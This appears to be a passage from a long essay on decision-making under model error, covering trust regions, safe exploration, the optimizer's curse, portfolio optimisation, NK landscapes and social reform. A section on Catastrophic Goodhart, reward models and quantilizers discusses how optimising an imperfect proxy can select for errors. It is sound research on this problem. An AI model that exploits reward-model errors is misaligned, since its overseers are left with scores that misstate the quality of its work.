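How a small step is measured also matters. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, limits the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compare raising the probability of a rare word from 0.0001 to 0.01 with lowering that of a common word from 0.99 to 0.80. The first change multiplies the probability by 100, so PPO blocks any further increase. The second gives a ratio of 0.81, which PPO can allow, even though it moves about 19 times as much probability.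 Qi and colleagues found that training was more stable when they limited the amount of probability moved instead of the ratio. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a change early in an answer affects everything after it, so the limits should be tighter at the start.

### Exploring without crossing a safety limit

A trust-region algorithm often finds the edge of the region where its model is reliable by overstepping it, which is too dangerous for systems that cannot survive a single bad trial. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses its past measurements to certify options as safe and tries only those. They tested it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord.

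Suppose a chemical plant runs at 50 degrees and yields 16 units an hour, and a yield below 10 would damage it. The engineers know that the yield changes by at most 2 units per degree, so every temperature from 50 to 53 degrees must be safe. They try 53, measure a yield of 14, and can certify temperatures up to 55. If the yield falls by one unit for each degree above 53, they can gradually approach 57 degrees, where the yield reaches 10, but never go past that temperature.

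Now suppose the yield is below 10 between 57 and 60 degrees but rises to 25 at 70. SafeOpt will never find the better temperature because it can't cross the unsafe stretch. Its guarantee covers only the best option it can reach through safe ones. The engineers could still get to 70 degrees if another plant already ran safely at that temperature, which would give them a second starting point.

Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt uses cautious estimates and is safe only with high probability. It also relies on the limit of 2 units per degree, which comes from outside the data, much as an H-infinity designer has to supply a bound on the model's error. If the yield could fall by 3 units per degree, the first trial at 53 degrees might reduce it to 7.

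### How large an error can a plan survive?

An agent that cannot bound its model's error can ask how large an error each plan would survive. This is the basis of info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed. Let $u$ be the unknown quantity, $U(\alpha)$ all its values within a distance $\alpha$ of the best estimate, $R(q,u)$ the reward from plan $q$, and $r_c$ the least reward the agent will accept. The plan's robustness is

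$$\hat\alpha(q) = \max\left\{\alpha : \min_{u \in U(\alpha)} R(q,u) \ge r_c\right\}.$$

Suppose a firm estimates demand at 100 units. Plan A earns 20 if the estimate is right and 2 less for every unit of error in either direction. Plan B earns 14 if the estimate is right and 0.5 less for every unit of error. If the firm needs at least 10, Plan A can tolerate an error of 5 and Plan B an error of 8, so Plan B is more robust. If the firm needs at least 13, Plan A can tolerate an error of 3.5 and Plan B an error of 2, so Plan A is more robust. The method shows how much robustness an agent gives up by demanding a better result.

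The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objected that this is the wrong test for severe uncertainty, which Ben-Haim had presented as the theory's main use. The estimate may then be badly wrong, but the test measures only how far the true value can be from the estimate before the plan first fails. Suppose demand could be anything from 0 to 1,000, and Plan C earns 15 unless demand is between 105 and 106, when it earns nothing. If a plan must earn at least 10, Plan C has a robustness of 5 and ranks below Plan B. But Plan C meets the requirement over 99.9% of the possible range, compared with only 1.6% for Plan B.

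Ben-Haim replies that the theory sets no limit on $\alpha$, so it isn't confined to a small neighbourhood. This does not answer the objection, because nothing beyond a plan's first failure can affect its score. A stronger reply is that if small errors are much more likely than large ones, a plan that survives larger errors will often have a better chance of success. If errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, Plan B would fail about once in 16,000 times and Plan C about once in 200. With a standard deviation of 50, however, Plan B would fail about 87% of the time and Plan C less than 1%.

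Info-gap analysis is sensible when the estimate is fairly good, but Sniedovich is right that it is unsuitable when uncertainty is severe. An agent can reduce this problem by repeating the analysis from several very different estimates, if it can come up with them.

### Recording where the model has failed

The methods so far treat the model as reliable in a neighbourhood around one or more starting points. But a model can also be accurate everywhere except in a few places. *CMAX* (2020) describes a robot that plans to lift an object over an obstacle because its model treats the object as light. The object is actually heavy, and the robot's joints cannot raise it high enough. A planner that doesn't change its model will keep proposing the same path.

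CMAX leaves the model unchanged. When an action's result differs from the prediction, CMAX records the action, penalises it heavily, and plans again. The robot then takes the object behind the obstacle instead of over it. One wrong prediction is enough to mark an action as unreliable, while learning what the action does could take many trials. In a simulated pushing task, CMAX reached the goal more often and in fewer steps than methods that tried to learn the true behaviour.

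For a problem with $|S|$ states and $|X|$ wrongly modelled actions, CMAX guarantees that the robot reaches its goal within $|S|(|X|+1)$ steps, or 10,000 steps for 1,000 states and nine such actions. The guarantee holds only if there is always a path to the goal that avoids every action already marked as wrong. If the task is to open a door and the model omits the door's spring, every push differs from the prediction and no such path remains.

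CMAX can avoid a mistake only after making it. Other methods try to identify unreliable predictions before the agent acts on them. A common method trains several models and relies on their predictions where they agree. But models with the same structural fault may agree on a wrong answer, and more data will make them agree more closely without correcting it.

*Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) shows how a low spread of predictions can hide a serious error. In its example, an agent walks down a corridor, receives a small penalty for each step, and wins a prize if it arrives when a signal light is at full brightness. Two prize lights come on together when it wins. The signal light follows a fixed pattern that the model is too simple to represent, so the model gives each prize light an independent one-in-three chance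 of coming on. It therefore predicts a win with a probability of only 1/9.

Talvitie and colleagues then increased the number of prize lights to ten without changing the task. The model's predicted probability of a win fell to 1 in 59,049, and the variance in its predictions from this source fell by a factor of nearly 6,000. An agent that trusts low-variance predictions will therefore rely on the model more after the change, even though the model has become worse.

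Their alternative, bounding-box inference, ignores the probabilities and tracks only the highest and lowest values each quantity could take. Even when the model gives a win a very low probability, the win is still possible, so the range stays wide and the agent relies less on the model. In the ten-light task, with hand-written models, agents that judged reliability by variance did worse than an agent with no model. The bounding-box agent did better than all of them.

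The results were less clear on a harder task, swinging up a two-jointed arm. Nearly all the selective methods avoided the failures of an agent that trusted its model everywhere, but none was best throughout. Bounding boxes can become so wide that the agent hardly uses its model. The agent also has to learn the bounds from data, so they may miss an outcome it has never seen.

### Good forecasts, bad decisions

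Accurate forecasts don't guarantee that a model is reliable for decisions. *The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) shows this with simulated fisheries. In one simulation, a manager wanted both to protect cormorants and to catch herring and bass. One model accurately forecast the numbers of bass and cormorants, but the plan based on it achieved only 38% of the attainable benefit. A second model forecast much less accurately, yet the plan based on it came close to the best possible.

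A simpler fishery example shows how this can happen. The best policy is to keep the stock near the size at which it grows fastest. One model was wrong about how fast the fish would multiply but got that size nearly right. The other matched the true growth curve much more closely overall but put the peak at too small a stock, so a manager who used it caught too many fish.

That manager would see little sign of a problem, because the model predicted small stocks and modest harvests, and both occurred. Boettiger simulated another manager who started 99% confident in the model that gave the better policy and updated on each year's results. After one round, this manager had switched almost entirely to the model with the better forecasts, and then had smaller stocks and harvests than a manager who ignored the evidence. Good's theorem about free information does not apply because neither model was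 true.

A manager who only compared predicted with actual harvests would also have found a ratio close to 1. Trust-region theorems avoid this problem by requiring the model to have the right slope at the current position. The overfishing manager's model had the wrong slope, since it implied that leaving more fish in the water would reduce long-run harvests, when this would have increased them. The manager could discover the mistake by cutting the quota for a few years, although this would be a bad choice according to the model.

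Boettiger suggests such experiments but warns that they are not always wise. Boettiger also recommends considering a wider range of models. Another option is a rule that doesn't use forecasts, such as raising the harvest slightly when the stock has grown and lowering it slightly otherwise. The simulations can't show how often real managers fall into the trap, but they show that accurate past forecasts don't rule it out.

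### Choices that come only once

Any test that compares predictions with results often needs many trials. The café owner's last step had a predicted improvement of 1 and an actual improvement of 0.5. If weekly profits vary at random with a standard deviation of 2, the owner would need about 128 weeks at each setting to measure the improvement with a standard error of 0.25. The two settings together would take about five years, and the neighbourhood may change in that time.

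The trials must also leave the agent able to try again. Kakade and Langford assume that their agent can restart from a range of situations, which they acknowledge is a much stronger assumption than assuming only "irreversible" experience. A government that has sold a railway cannot reverse the sale as easily as a computer can return to its last position after a failed step.

This test does not work for one-off choices. A country deciding whether to adopt a shared currency can calculate the predicted improvement, but it will learn the actual improvement only after joining, when it has no similar decision left to make. It can check how well the same model predicted the results for countries that joined earlier, but it must judge without a trial whether its own economy is similar enough for their experience to apply.

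## Does a wider search select plans for their errors?

A planner often has to rank untried plans. The top plan usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the planner has overrated it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when every estimate is right on average.

### Why the winner disappoints

Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of plan $i$, and $V_i$ an estimate of it that is right on average. If the planner picks the plan $i^*$ with the highest estimate, then

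$$E[V_{i^*}] = E[\max_i V_i] \;\ge\; \max_i E[V_i] = \max_i \mu_i \;\ge\; E[\mu_{i^*}].$$

The first inequality holds because taking the maximum favours plans with positive errors. The second holds because no plan is worth more than the best one. So, on average, the winning plan's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher whenever errors can change which plan wins.

The gap grows with the number of plans. If all the plans are equally good, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the planner overrates the winner by these amounts:

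| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The curse is weaker when the plans differ in true value, because the best plan can then win without a lucky error. Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three plans in their correction to the original paper. If the plans' true values are 1 apart, the planner picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates the winner by 0.54. If they are 3 apart, the planner picks the best one 98% of the time and the overestimate falls to 0.07. Because of a simulation error, the original paper had reported less than half the correct overestimate in the first case.

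Auctions have a similar problem, the *winner's curse*, because the bidder who most overrates an item tends to win it. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth \$8.00, in which the winning bid averaged \$10.01. It also reports that bidders made some profit when three or four competed, but lost money when six or seven did. In a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases, the winning bids totalled \$900 million and the second-highest bids \$370 million. This gap shows that the bidders' judgements differed widely, but not that the winners overpaid, since the second-highest bids may have been too low.

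### When the curse changes the decision

A plan with an inflated estimate can still be the best choice, as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If a planner starts out knowing equally little about every plan and judges them all equally well, the one with the highest estimate is the best bet, though the planner should expect it to turn out worse than estimated.

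The inflation matters when the planner compares the winner with something else, such as a shorter plan. Gelman's example is a decision tree with many branches and a choice between two options on each. Picking the better-looking option is right on every branch, but adding up the winners' estimates overstates the value of the whole tree. By the same logic, if each estimate has an error of 1, a plan with twenty successive choices between two equally good options would look about 11 units better than it is, compared with 0.56 for a plan with one such choice.

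It also matters when the planner judges some plans more accurately than others, and planners usually judge near plans more accurately than far ones. Suppose there are ten near plans, each worth 1, which the planner judges almost exactly, and some far plans, each worth 0, which it judges with an error of 1.

| Far plans considered | Chance of picking a far plan | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
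| 1 | 16% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.18 |
| 100 | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |

With a hundred far plans, the planner picks one that looks worth 2.5 but gets nothing. A planner that considered only the near plans would have got 1. The subset argument for global planning does not rule this out, because it applies only to true values.

### The Bayesian reply

An advocate of global planning will object that this planner has misused the estimates. An estimate of 2.5 for a far plan is evidence about its value, and the planner should combine it with what they already know about such plans. If the true values of far plans have a mean of $m$ and a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then with normal distributions the expected value of a plan with estimate $V$ is

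$$m + s(V - m), \qquad s = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

Statisticians call this *shrinkage* because it moves each estimate towards the mean. It removes the optimiser's curse if the prior is right. The adjusted value is the plan's expected value given all the estimates, and those estimates already determine which plan comes top, so choosing the top plan adds no bias.

In the example, the far plans are all worth 0, so $\tau = 0$ and $s = 0$. The planner adjusts every far estimate to zero and picks a near plan. But if the true values of far plans have a standard deviation of 2, then $s = 0.8$. The highest of a hundred estimates will be about 5.6, and that plan will be worth about 4.5 on average, so the wide search wins easily.

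| True spread of far plans ($\tau$) | Shrinkage factor ($s$) | Best of 100 looks worth | Is worth on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 4.5 |

The case for a wide search depends on how much the true values of far plans vary compared with the errors in estimating them. In this example, taking the best-looking far plan beats taking a near plan once the spread in true values exceeds about 0.7. A planner who shrinks the estimates correctly never loses by looking further, because they can still choose a near plan.

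The average quality of distant plans matters too. If their values average −4 with a standard deviation of 2, the best-looking of a hundred will seem to be worth 1.6 but be worth only 0.5. A wide search is therefore riskier for an agency whose present policy is already good.

### Where the prior comes from

The planner can often estimate the spread of the true values from the estimates themselves. The variance of the estimates should be $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$, so if a hundred estimates have a variance of 5 and the errors have a variance of 1, the true values have a variance of about 4. This is a simple use of a hierarchical prior.

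The method fails if the planner assumes the wrong error size. Suppose all the far plans are worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, but the planner assumes 0.5. The estimates have a variance of 1, so the planner attributes 0.75 of it to real differences between plans and multiplies the estimates by 0.75. The best far plan still has an estimated value of 1.9, so the planner picks it over a near plan worth 1.

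An error that affects all the distant plans is harder to detect. If the model overrates every distant plan by 3, the spread of the estimates doesn't change, so the planner concludes that these plans are all worth about 3. Shrinking the estimates towards their own average doesn't reduce this error. Misspecified models are likely to produce such errors, because one missing mechanism can affect every plan that takes the agent into unfamiliar conditions.

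Companies that run thousands of online experiments face the winner's curse when they use the same data to pick the best version of a product and to measure its benefit. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the prior, arguably most of all after this kind of selection. They propose a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to reduce this. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction also depends on whether the company wants to estimate the winner's benefit accurately or to avoid picking the wrong version. If the company can afford it, a fresh experiment on the winner avoids most of these problems, because the lucky errors that made it win usually won't recur.

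### Portfolios: optimisation against equal shares

Investment provides a demanding test. An investor can estimate each asset's average return, its volatility and how it moves with the others, then calculate the portfolio with the best balance of return and risk. Or they can ignore the estimates and divide the money equally among the assets.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, used seven sets of monthly returns to compare fourteen optimising methods with dividing the money equally among the assets. Each optimising method chose each month's portfolio using data from the preceding months, typically the last 60 or 120. None was consistently better than equal division in risk-adjusted return, value to a risk-averse investor, or the amount of trading required.

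Their earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), shows how a small error can mislead an optimiser. Two assets each return 8% a year on average with a volatility of 20%, and they move almost exactly together (a correlation of 0.99). The best portfolio puts half the money in each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the optimiser puts 635% of the money in it and bets 535% against the other. The investor expects this portfolio to return about 14%, but on average it returns 8%, the same as the equal portfolio, with a volatility of 26% instead of 20%.

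DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, for assets resembling American shares, the basic optimising method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat an equal split across 25 assets, and over 6,000 months (500 years) with 50 assets.

Shrinkage helps to explain such long periods. With a volatility of 20%, ten years of data leave an error of about 6.3 percentage points in an asset's average annual return. If true average returns differ with a standard deviation of 2 points, the shrinkage factor is only 0.09. Reaching 0.5 would take a century of data. Markets are poorly suited to a wide search because investors compete away obvious differences in returns, while the noise remains.

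Several of the fourteen methods used Bayesian corrections but did not reliably beat equal shares. In general, methods that accounted for estimation error without restricting the portfolio did much worse than those that banned bets against assets. This is evidence for limiting the options when the prior is doubtful. The method with the best return for its risk banned these bets, minimised volatility and ignored estimated returns, but it did not do significantly better than equal shares on any of the seven datasets.

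Kritzman, Page and Turkington blamed the data instead of the optimisation in *In Defense of Optimization* (2010), arguing that short moving windows often give implausible expected returns. They found that optimised portfolios usually beat equally weighted ones when investors used simple but sensible inputs, such as estimates from longer periods. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell found in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (2019) that investors with even modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from optimising, and gain more when they consider more assets. Both findings fit the Bayesian reply, since better estimates need less shrinkage and make a wide search more valuable.

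*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeats the original comparison with data up to 2023. The table gives the Sharpe ratio (average return above that of a safe asset, divided by volatility) for the basic optimising method and equal shares.

| Dataset | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised on the previous ten years | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
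| Sectors of the S&P 500 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| American industries | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| National share indexes | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| American market and two related portfolios | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Shares grouped by size and value, 21 assets | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Shares grouped by size and value, 24 assets | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

No method beat equal shares on every dataset and measure, although more methods did so on some of them than in the original study. Using all the past data instead of a moving window did not produce a consistent winner either, which counts somewhat against Kritzman and colleagues. But beating equal shares everywhere is a hard standard. On the last dataset, basic optimisation achieved more than twice the Sharpe ratio of equal shares, a statistically significant difference. The evidence supports equal shares as a default for investors with short records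 and no forecasting skill, but does not show that optimisation is useless.

### When a few errors are enormous

The examples so far assume that very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose instead that one estimate in a thousand contains a data-entry mistake that adds a random amount of up to 1,000. Apart from these mistakes, the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2.

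| Plans searched | Average true value of the top-ranked plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | About 0 |

Widening the search helps at first, then hurts, because a planner who looks at enough plans will almost certainly find one with a mistakenly high estimate and pick it. Multiplying every estimate by 0.8 doesn't help, since it leaves the ranking unchanged. A planner who knew about these mistakes would distrust any estimate above about 11 and choose the plan with the highest remaining estimate. But a planner who has seen only a few hundred estimates may never have seen such a mistake.

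Mathematicians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied an estimate $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is an independent error. They proved that if $X$ has a heavy enough tail and $V$ a much lighter one, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid U \ge t] = E[V].$$

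Options with extremely high estimates are then no better on average than options picked at random. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and true values have no upper limit, the average true value rises without limit as the planner demands a higher estimate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also conclude in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the harm from optimising an imperfect measure depends critically on the tail of its errors.

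Limiting the average change in behaviour may not help. Suppose the chance that a trusted policy produces an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so errors above a million have a probability of $10^{-18}$. A new policy that raises this probability to one in 100,000, and otherwise behaves as before, increases the estimated value by at least 10 but hardly changes the true value. Its relative entropy from the trusted policy is about 0.0003, well within the limit of 0.01 used in the experiments with simulated walking robots.

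Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two *reward models*, which score a language model's answers by how much people are likely to approve of them. Most of the scores they sampled looked light-tailed, and a deliberate search for extreme scores found only small gains. They could not search all of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible answers, and light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors but not proof.

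Even when errors have light tails, selecting for higher estimates can lead to worse choices if the errors depend on true values. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner judges options exactly if their true values lie outside the range −1 to 1, but judges the rest with an error of standard deviation 2. The errors average zero at every true value, but nearly all the very high estimates belong to mediocre options, so raising the estimate required for selection eventually lowers the average true value of the options selected.

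Errors often depend on true values because the measure leaves something out. In Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a planner cares equally about happiness $x$ and beauty $y$ but can measure only happiness. Resources limit the planner to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, so maximising happiness leads to $x = 4.25$ and $y = 0$. This lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 if the planner started with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the planner started with 2 of each.

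### Choosing from the top of a trusted list

Jessica Taylor proposed a rule for choosing actions when we suspect such errors but cannot describe them. A *quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution $\gamma$ over actions, such as those people ordinarily take, and ranks the actions by estimated value. It then samples from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, choosing each action in proportion to its probability under $\gamma$. With $q = 1$ it imitates ordinary behaviour, and as $q$ approaches zero it approaches a maximiser.

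A quantilizer never makes any action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $\gamma$. So if $Q(a)$ is its probability of choosing action $a$ and $c(a) \ge 0$ is any hidden harm from that action, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)c(a).$$

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common plans whose estimated values have a standard deviation of 1. One of them has a hidden flaw that lowers its true value by 100, and in the worst case that plan has the highest estimate.

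| Rule | Average estimated value | Expected hidden cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick any plan at random | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Pick from the top 10% | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Pick from the top 1% | 2.64 | 10 | −7.4 |
| Pick the top plan | 3.24 | 100 | −96.8 |

The planner gives up some of the estimated benefit in exchange for this protection. If there were no hidden harm, picking from the top 10% would give 1.75 instead of 3.24. The planner also cannot choose a plan that has zero probability under $\gamma$, however good the plan is. The bound is relative to ordinary behaviour, so if that behaviour is already dangerous, ten times its expected harm may be intolerable.

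The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, acknowledges in *New paper* (2015) that quantilizers can also behave badly over repeated decisions. Suppose harm comes only from a particular combination of six choices. If the planner picks from the top 10% each time, that combination can become a million times more likely than under ordinary behaviour. Treating the six choices as one plan limits the increase to tenfold, but the planner then has to consider the whole sequence in advance.

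*When to use quantilization* explains that quantilization gives the best guarantee when the effects missing from the estimates can be very harmful but not very beneficial. If the possible hidden harm is small, a maximiser may do better. If ordinary actions also have large hidden benefits, a quantilizer may lose them by avoiding the actions that produce them, and only imitation keeps a guarantee.

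A simpler version is to draw $N$ plans from the trusted distribution and take the one with the highest estimated value. *Explained simply* describes this as almost as good. With ten draws, no plan can become more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, so the limit on expected harm is the same as for picking from the top 10%. The chosen plan's estimated value averages 1.54, compared with 1.75 for the top 10%. A planner can therefore limit the damage from unknown errors by considering fewer plans, provided they come from a source that is already fairly safe.

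## How often does step-by-step improvement stop short of the best?

An agent that considers only nearby plans avoids some distant plans that look better than they are, but it may stop at a local optimum much worse than the best plan. How often this happens, and how much value is lost, depends mainly on how the parts of a plan affect one another.

### A landscape with adjustable interactions

In the 1980s, the biologist Stuart Kauffman and colleagues developed a model in which researchers can set the amount of interaction. Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, describe options made of $N$ parts, such as the genes of an organism. In the simplest version, each part has two possible states. Its contribution to the option's value depends on its own state and on the states of $K$ other parts:

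$$V(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_i(x_i,\ \text{states of } K \text{ other parts}).$$

The computer draws each contribution $\phi_i$ at random between 0 and 1, with a fresh draw for every combination of states. Two options are neighbours if they differ in one part.

Suppose a café owner has ten yes-or-no decisions to make, such as whether to serve lunch and whether to take bookings, which gives 1,024 possible combinations. If $K = 0$, the right answer to each question does not depend on the others, so the landscape has one peak and the owner will always reach the best combination by settling the questions one at a time.

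If $K = 9$, every decision affects the value of all the others. Changing one decision redraws all ten contributions, so the values of neighbouring combinations are unrelated. A combination is a local optimum if it beats its ten neighbours, which happens one time in 11. The average number of local optima is therefore $2^N/(N+1)$, which for $N = 10$ is 1,024/11, or about 93. The owner could get stuck at any of the 92 or so that are not the best.

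Even slight interaction between parts can produce many local optima. In *Rigorous Results for the NK Model*, Durrett and Limic (2003) studied landscapes in which each part's contribution depends on only one other part. For one distribution of the contributions, they calculated that the expected number of local optima grows by about 15% with each additional part. In 1,000 simulations of landscapes of the same kind with 96 parts, the number ranged from 128 to more than 30 million.

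Kauffman and Weinberger applied the model to the immune system, which improves its antibodies through small mutations. In the model, climbs get shorter as $K$ rises, because local optima become more common. Antibodies typically improve for six to eight steps, which matched a $K$ of about 40. At that value, the model also roughly agreed with several other observations, although Kauffman and Weinberger acknowledged that nobody knew the real landscape.

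The pattern of interactions matters as well as their strength. A landscape can have more than one peak only if it contains two changes that each reverse the other's effect from harmful to helpful or the other way round, as the two investments do in the big push. Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima*, measure interaction by $\gamma$, the correlation between a change's effect before and after some other change. In landscapes with no special structure, the expected share of such pairs is

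$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\left(\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\right),$$

which is zero without interaction ($\gamma = 1$) and one third when the correlation is zero. In these landscapes, $\gamma$ and the number of parts also determine the expected number of peaks.

When Ghafari and colleagues kept the average amount of interaction the same but concentrated it in a small share of the parts, the number of local optima fell sharply, because each of the other parts had one best state regardless of the rest. Grouping the interactions into separate blocks raised the number slightly. A government whose tax, pension and housing rules interact strongly, but whose other policies work almost independently, may therefore face far fewer local optima than its total amount of interaction suggests.

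### How good are the stopping places?

The number of local optima does not show how much an agent loses by stopping at one. Durrett and Limic report results by Steven Evans and David Steinsaltz for landscapes with $K = 1$ and many parts, where contributions average 1 and have no upper limit. A local optimum is worth about 1.62 per part on average, and the best option about 1.79. An agent that stops at a local optimum therefore gets, on average, nearly 80% of the possible gain over a random option.

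With full interaction, the loss is much larger. A local optimum is then simply the best of $N + 1$ random options, which gives these approximate values:

| Parts, all interacting | Average option | Average local optimum | Best option | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 9% |

An agent that improves step by step may do somewhat better than the average local optimum, since higher peaks can often be reached from more places. But the trend is clear, and according to *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, Kauffman called it a "complexity catastrophe". With more parts, each option's value is an average of more random contributions, so neighbours differ less and the best of them is hardly better than the rest.

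When interactions are few, the good local optima also tend to lie close together. Durrett and Limic show a simulated landscape with 256 parts, $K = 1$ and almost 70 trillion local optima. Two random options would differ in about 128 parts, but a typical local optimum differed from the best option in only 40 to 75, and higher optima were generally closer to it. An agent that has found one good plan therefore has some evidence about where to find a better one.

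A global planner has trouble with rugged landscapes too. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013) cites a proof by Weinberger that checking whether an NK landscape contains an option above a given value is NP-complete when $K$ is at least 3. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case. So although local search may stop well below the best option, a planner that must find the best one may never finish if there are a few hundred interacting parts.

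### Why copying the ideal one piece at a time can fail

A version of this problem arises in economics. In 1956, Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for its best outcome, meeting more of the others may make things worse. This result is called the *general theory of second best*.

For example, suppose a chemical costs 2 per tonne to make, and each tonne does damage worth 6 to people downstream. If the industry sells $Q$ tonnes, the price is $12 - Q$. After subtracting the production cost and the damage, the total benefit to society is $4Q - Q^2/2$, which is highest at 4 tonnes. An ideal economy would have competing producers and charge them for the damage.

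| | No charge for damage | Charge of 6 per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| **Monopoly** | 5 tonnes, benefit 7.5 | 2 tonnes, benefit 6 |
| **Competition** | 10 tonnes, benefit −10 | 4 tonnes, benefit 8 |

A monopoly with no charge meets neither condition but is better than either arrangement that meets only one. The monopolist restricts output to keep the price up, which also limits the pollution. If the government breaks up the monopoly, output doubles and the benefit falls by 17.5. If it introduces the charge alone, output falls too far.

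This is a serious problem for a reformer who follows a general rule such as "more competition is better", or who adopts features of the ideal one by one. It is less serious for a reformer who estimates the whole effect of each change, who in this example would leave the monopoly alone and end up only 0.5 short of the ideal. Lipsey and Lancaster's result shows how piecemeal reform can get stuck, but it is stronger evidence against the assumption that a society improves whenever it becomes more like the ideal.

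Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, treats the theorem as one case of a wider difficulty, that an institution's effect depends on which others are in place. More generous welfare and open borders might each improve a country, but both together might cost more than it can afford. Reforms also affect which later reforms are possible. A reform may create an interest group that blocks any further change, or provoke a backlash that reverses the reform.

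### Should reformers aim at an ideal?

Political philosophers disagree about whether reformers should respond to these difficulties by working towards an ideal society. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen compares social progress to climbing in the mountains. *Pursuing social progress* (Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens, 2026) summarises his argument that a climber who wants to get higher does not need to know where the highest peak is, and that knowing it would not be enough. On this view, people should look for the injustices around them and find ways to remove them.

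The philosopher A. John Simmons replied in 2010 that step-by-step improvement could leave society on the wrong mountain. Barrett quotes his warning that solving particular problems may "retard", "stall" or "permanently block" progress towards overall justice. A climber who only goes up can't cross a valley to a higher mountain, so anyone who wants to reach the highest peak needs to know where it is.

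Gerald Gaus made the conflict more precise with the NK model. In *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, he borrows a simplified picture of society from the social scientist Scott Page, in which a market, a bureaucracy or a democratic vote can run each area of policy. With three options for each area, ten areas allow 59,049 arrangements.

In Gaus's example, a bureaucracy decides on public goods such as roads, and markets govern private goods, incomes and jobs. A socialist rates this society at 50. The socialist's ideal, rated at 100, would keep the market for private goods and put the other three areas to a vote. Letting people vote on public goods would be a step towards the ideal, but if rich people dominated the vote, the rating would fall to 40. Letting a bureaucracy set incomes might instead raise the rating to 60, but would lead away from the ideal by strengthening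 an elite of experts. Gaus calls this dilemma "The Choice" and argues that it becomes almost certain to arise as the number of institutions and their interactions grows.

If that were the only consideration, the better choice would depend on the odds of reaching the ideal. Suppose society would stay at 60 if it took the local improvement. If it headed for the ideal instead, it would reach 100 with probability $p$ and otherwise stay at 40. Heading for the ideal is better on average when $p$ is above one third, ignoring how long it takes to get there.

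But Gaus doubts that anyone could know the 100. He argues that people can judge with any confidence only arrangements similar to their own, a limit he calls the *neighbourhood constraint*. In a passage Barrett quotes, Gaus argues that an error about one institution spreads to predictions about those connected to it, so errors multiply with every feature that changes. He adds that people would almost certainly re-evaluate the ideal as they approached it, and might find that they had already passed it.

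This argument is strongest for societies unlike any that have existed, because a country can look abroad for evidence about other kinds. But Barrett thinks reformers need to know whether society can reach the ideal and which steps lead towards it, as well as how good it would be, and this means forecasting inventions, wars and political reactions over generations.

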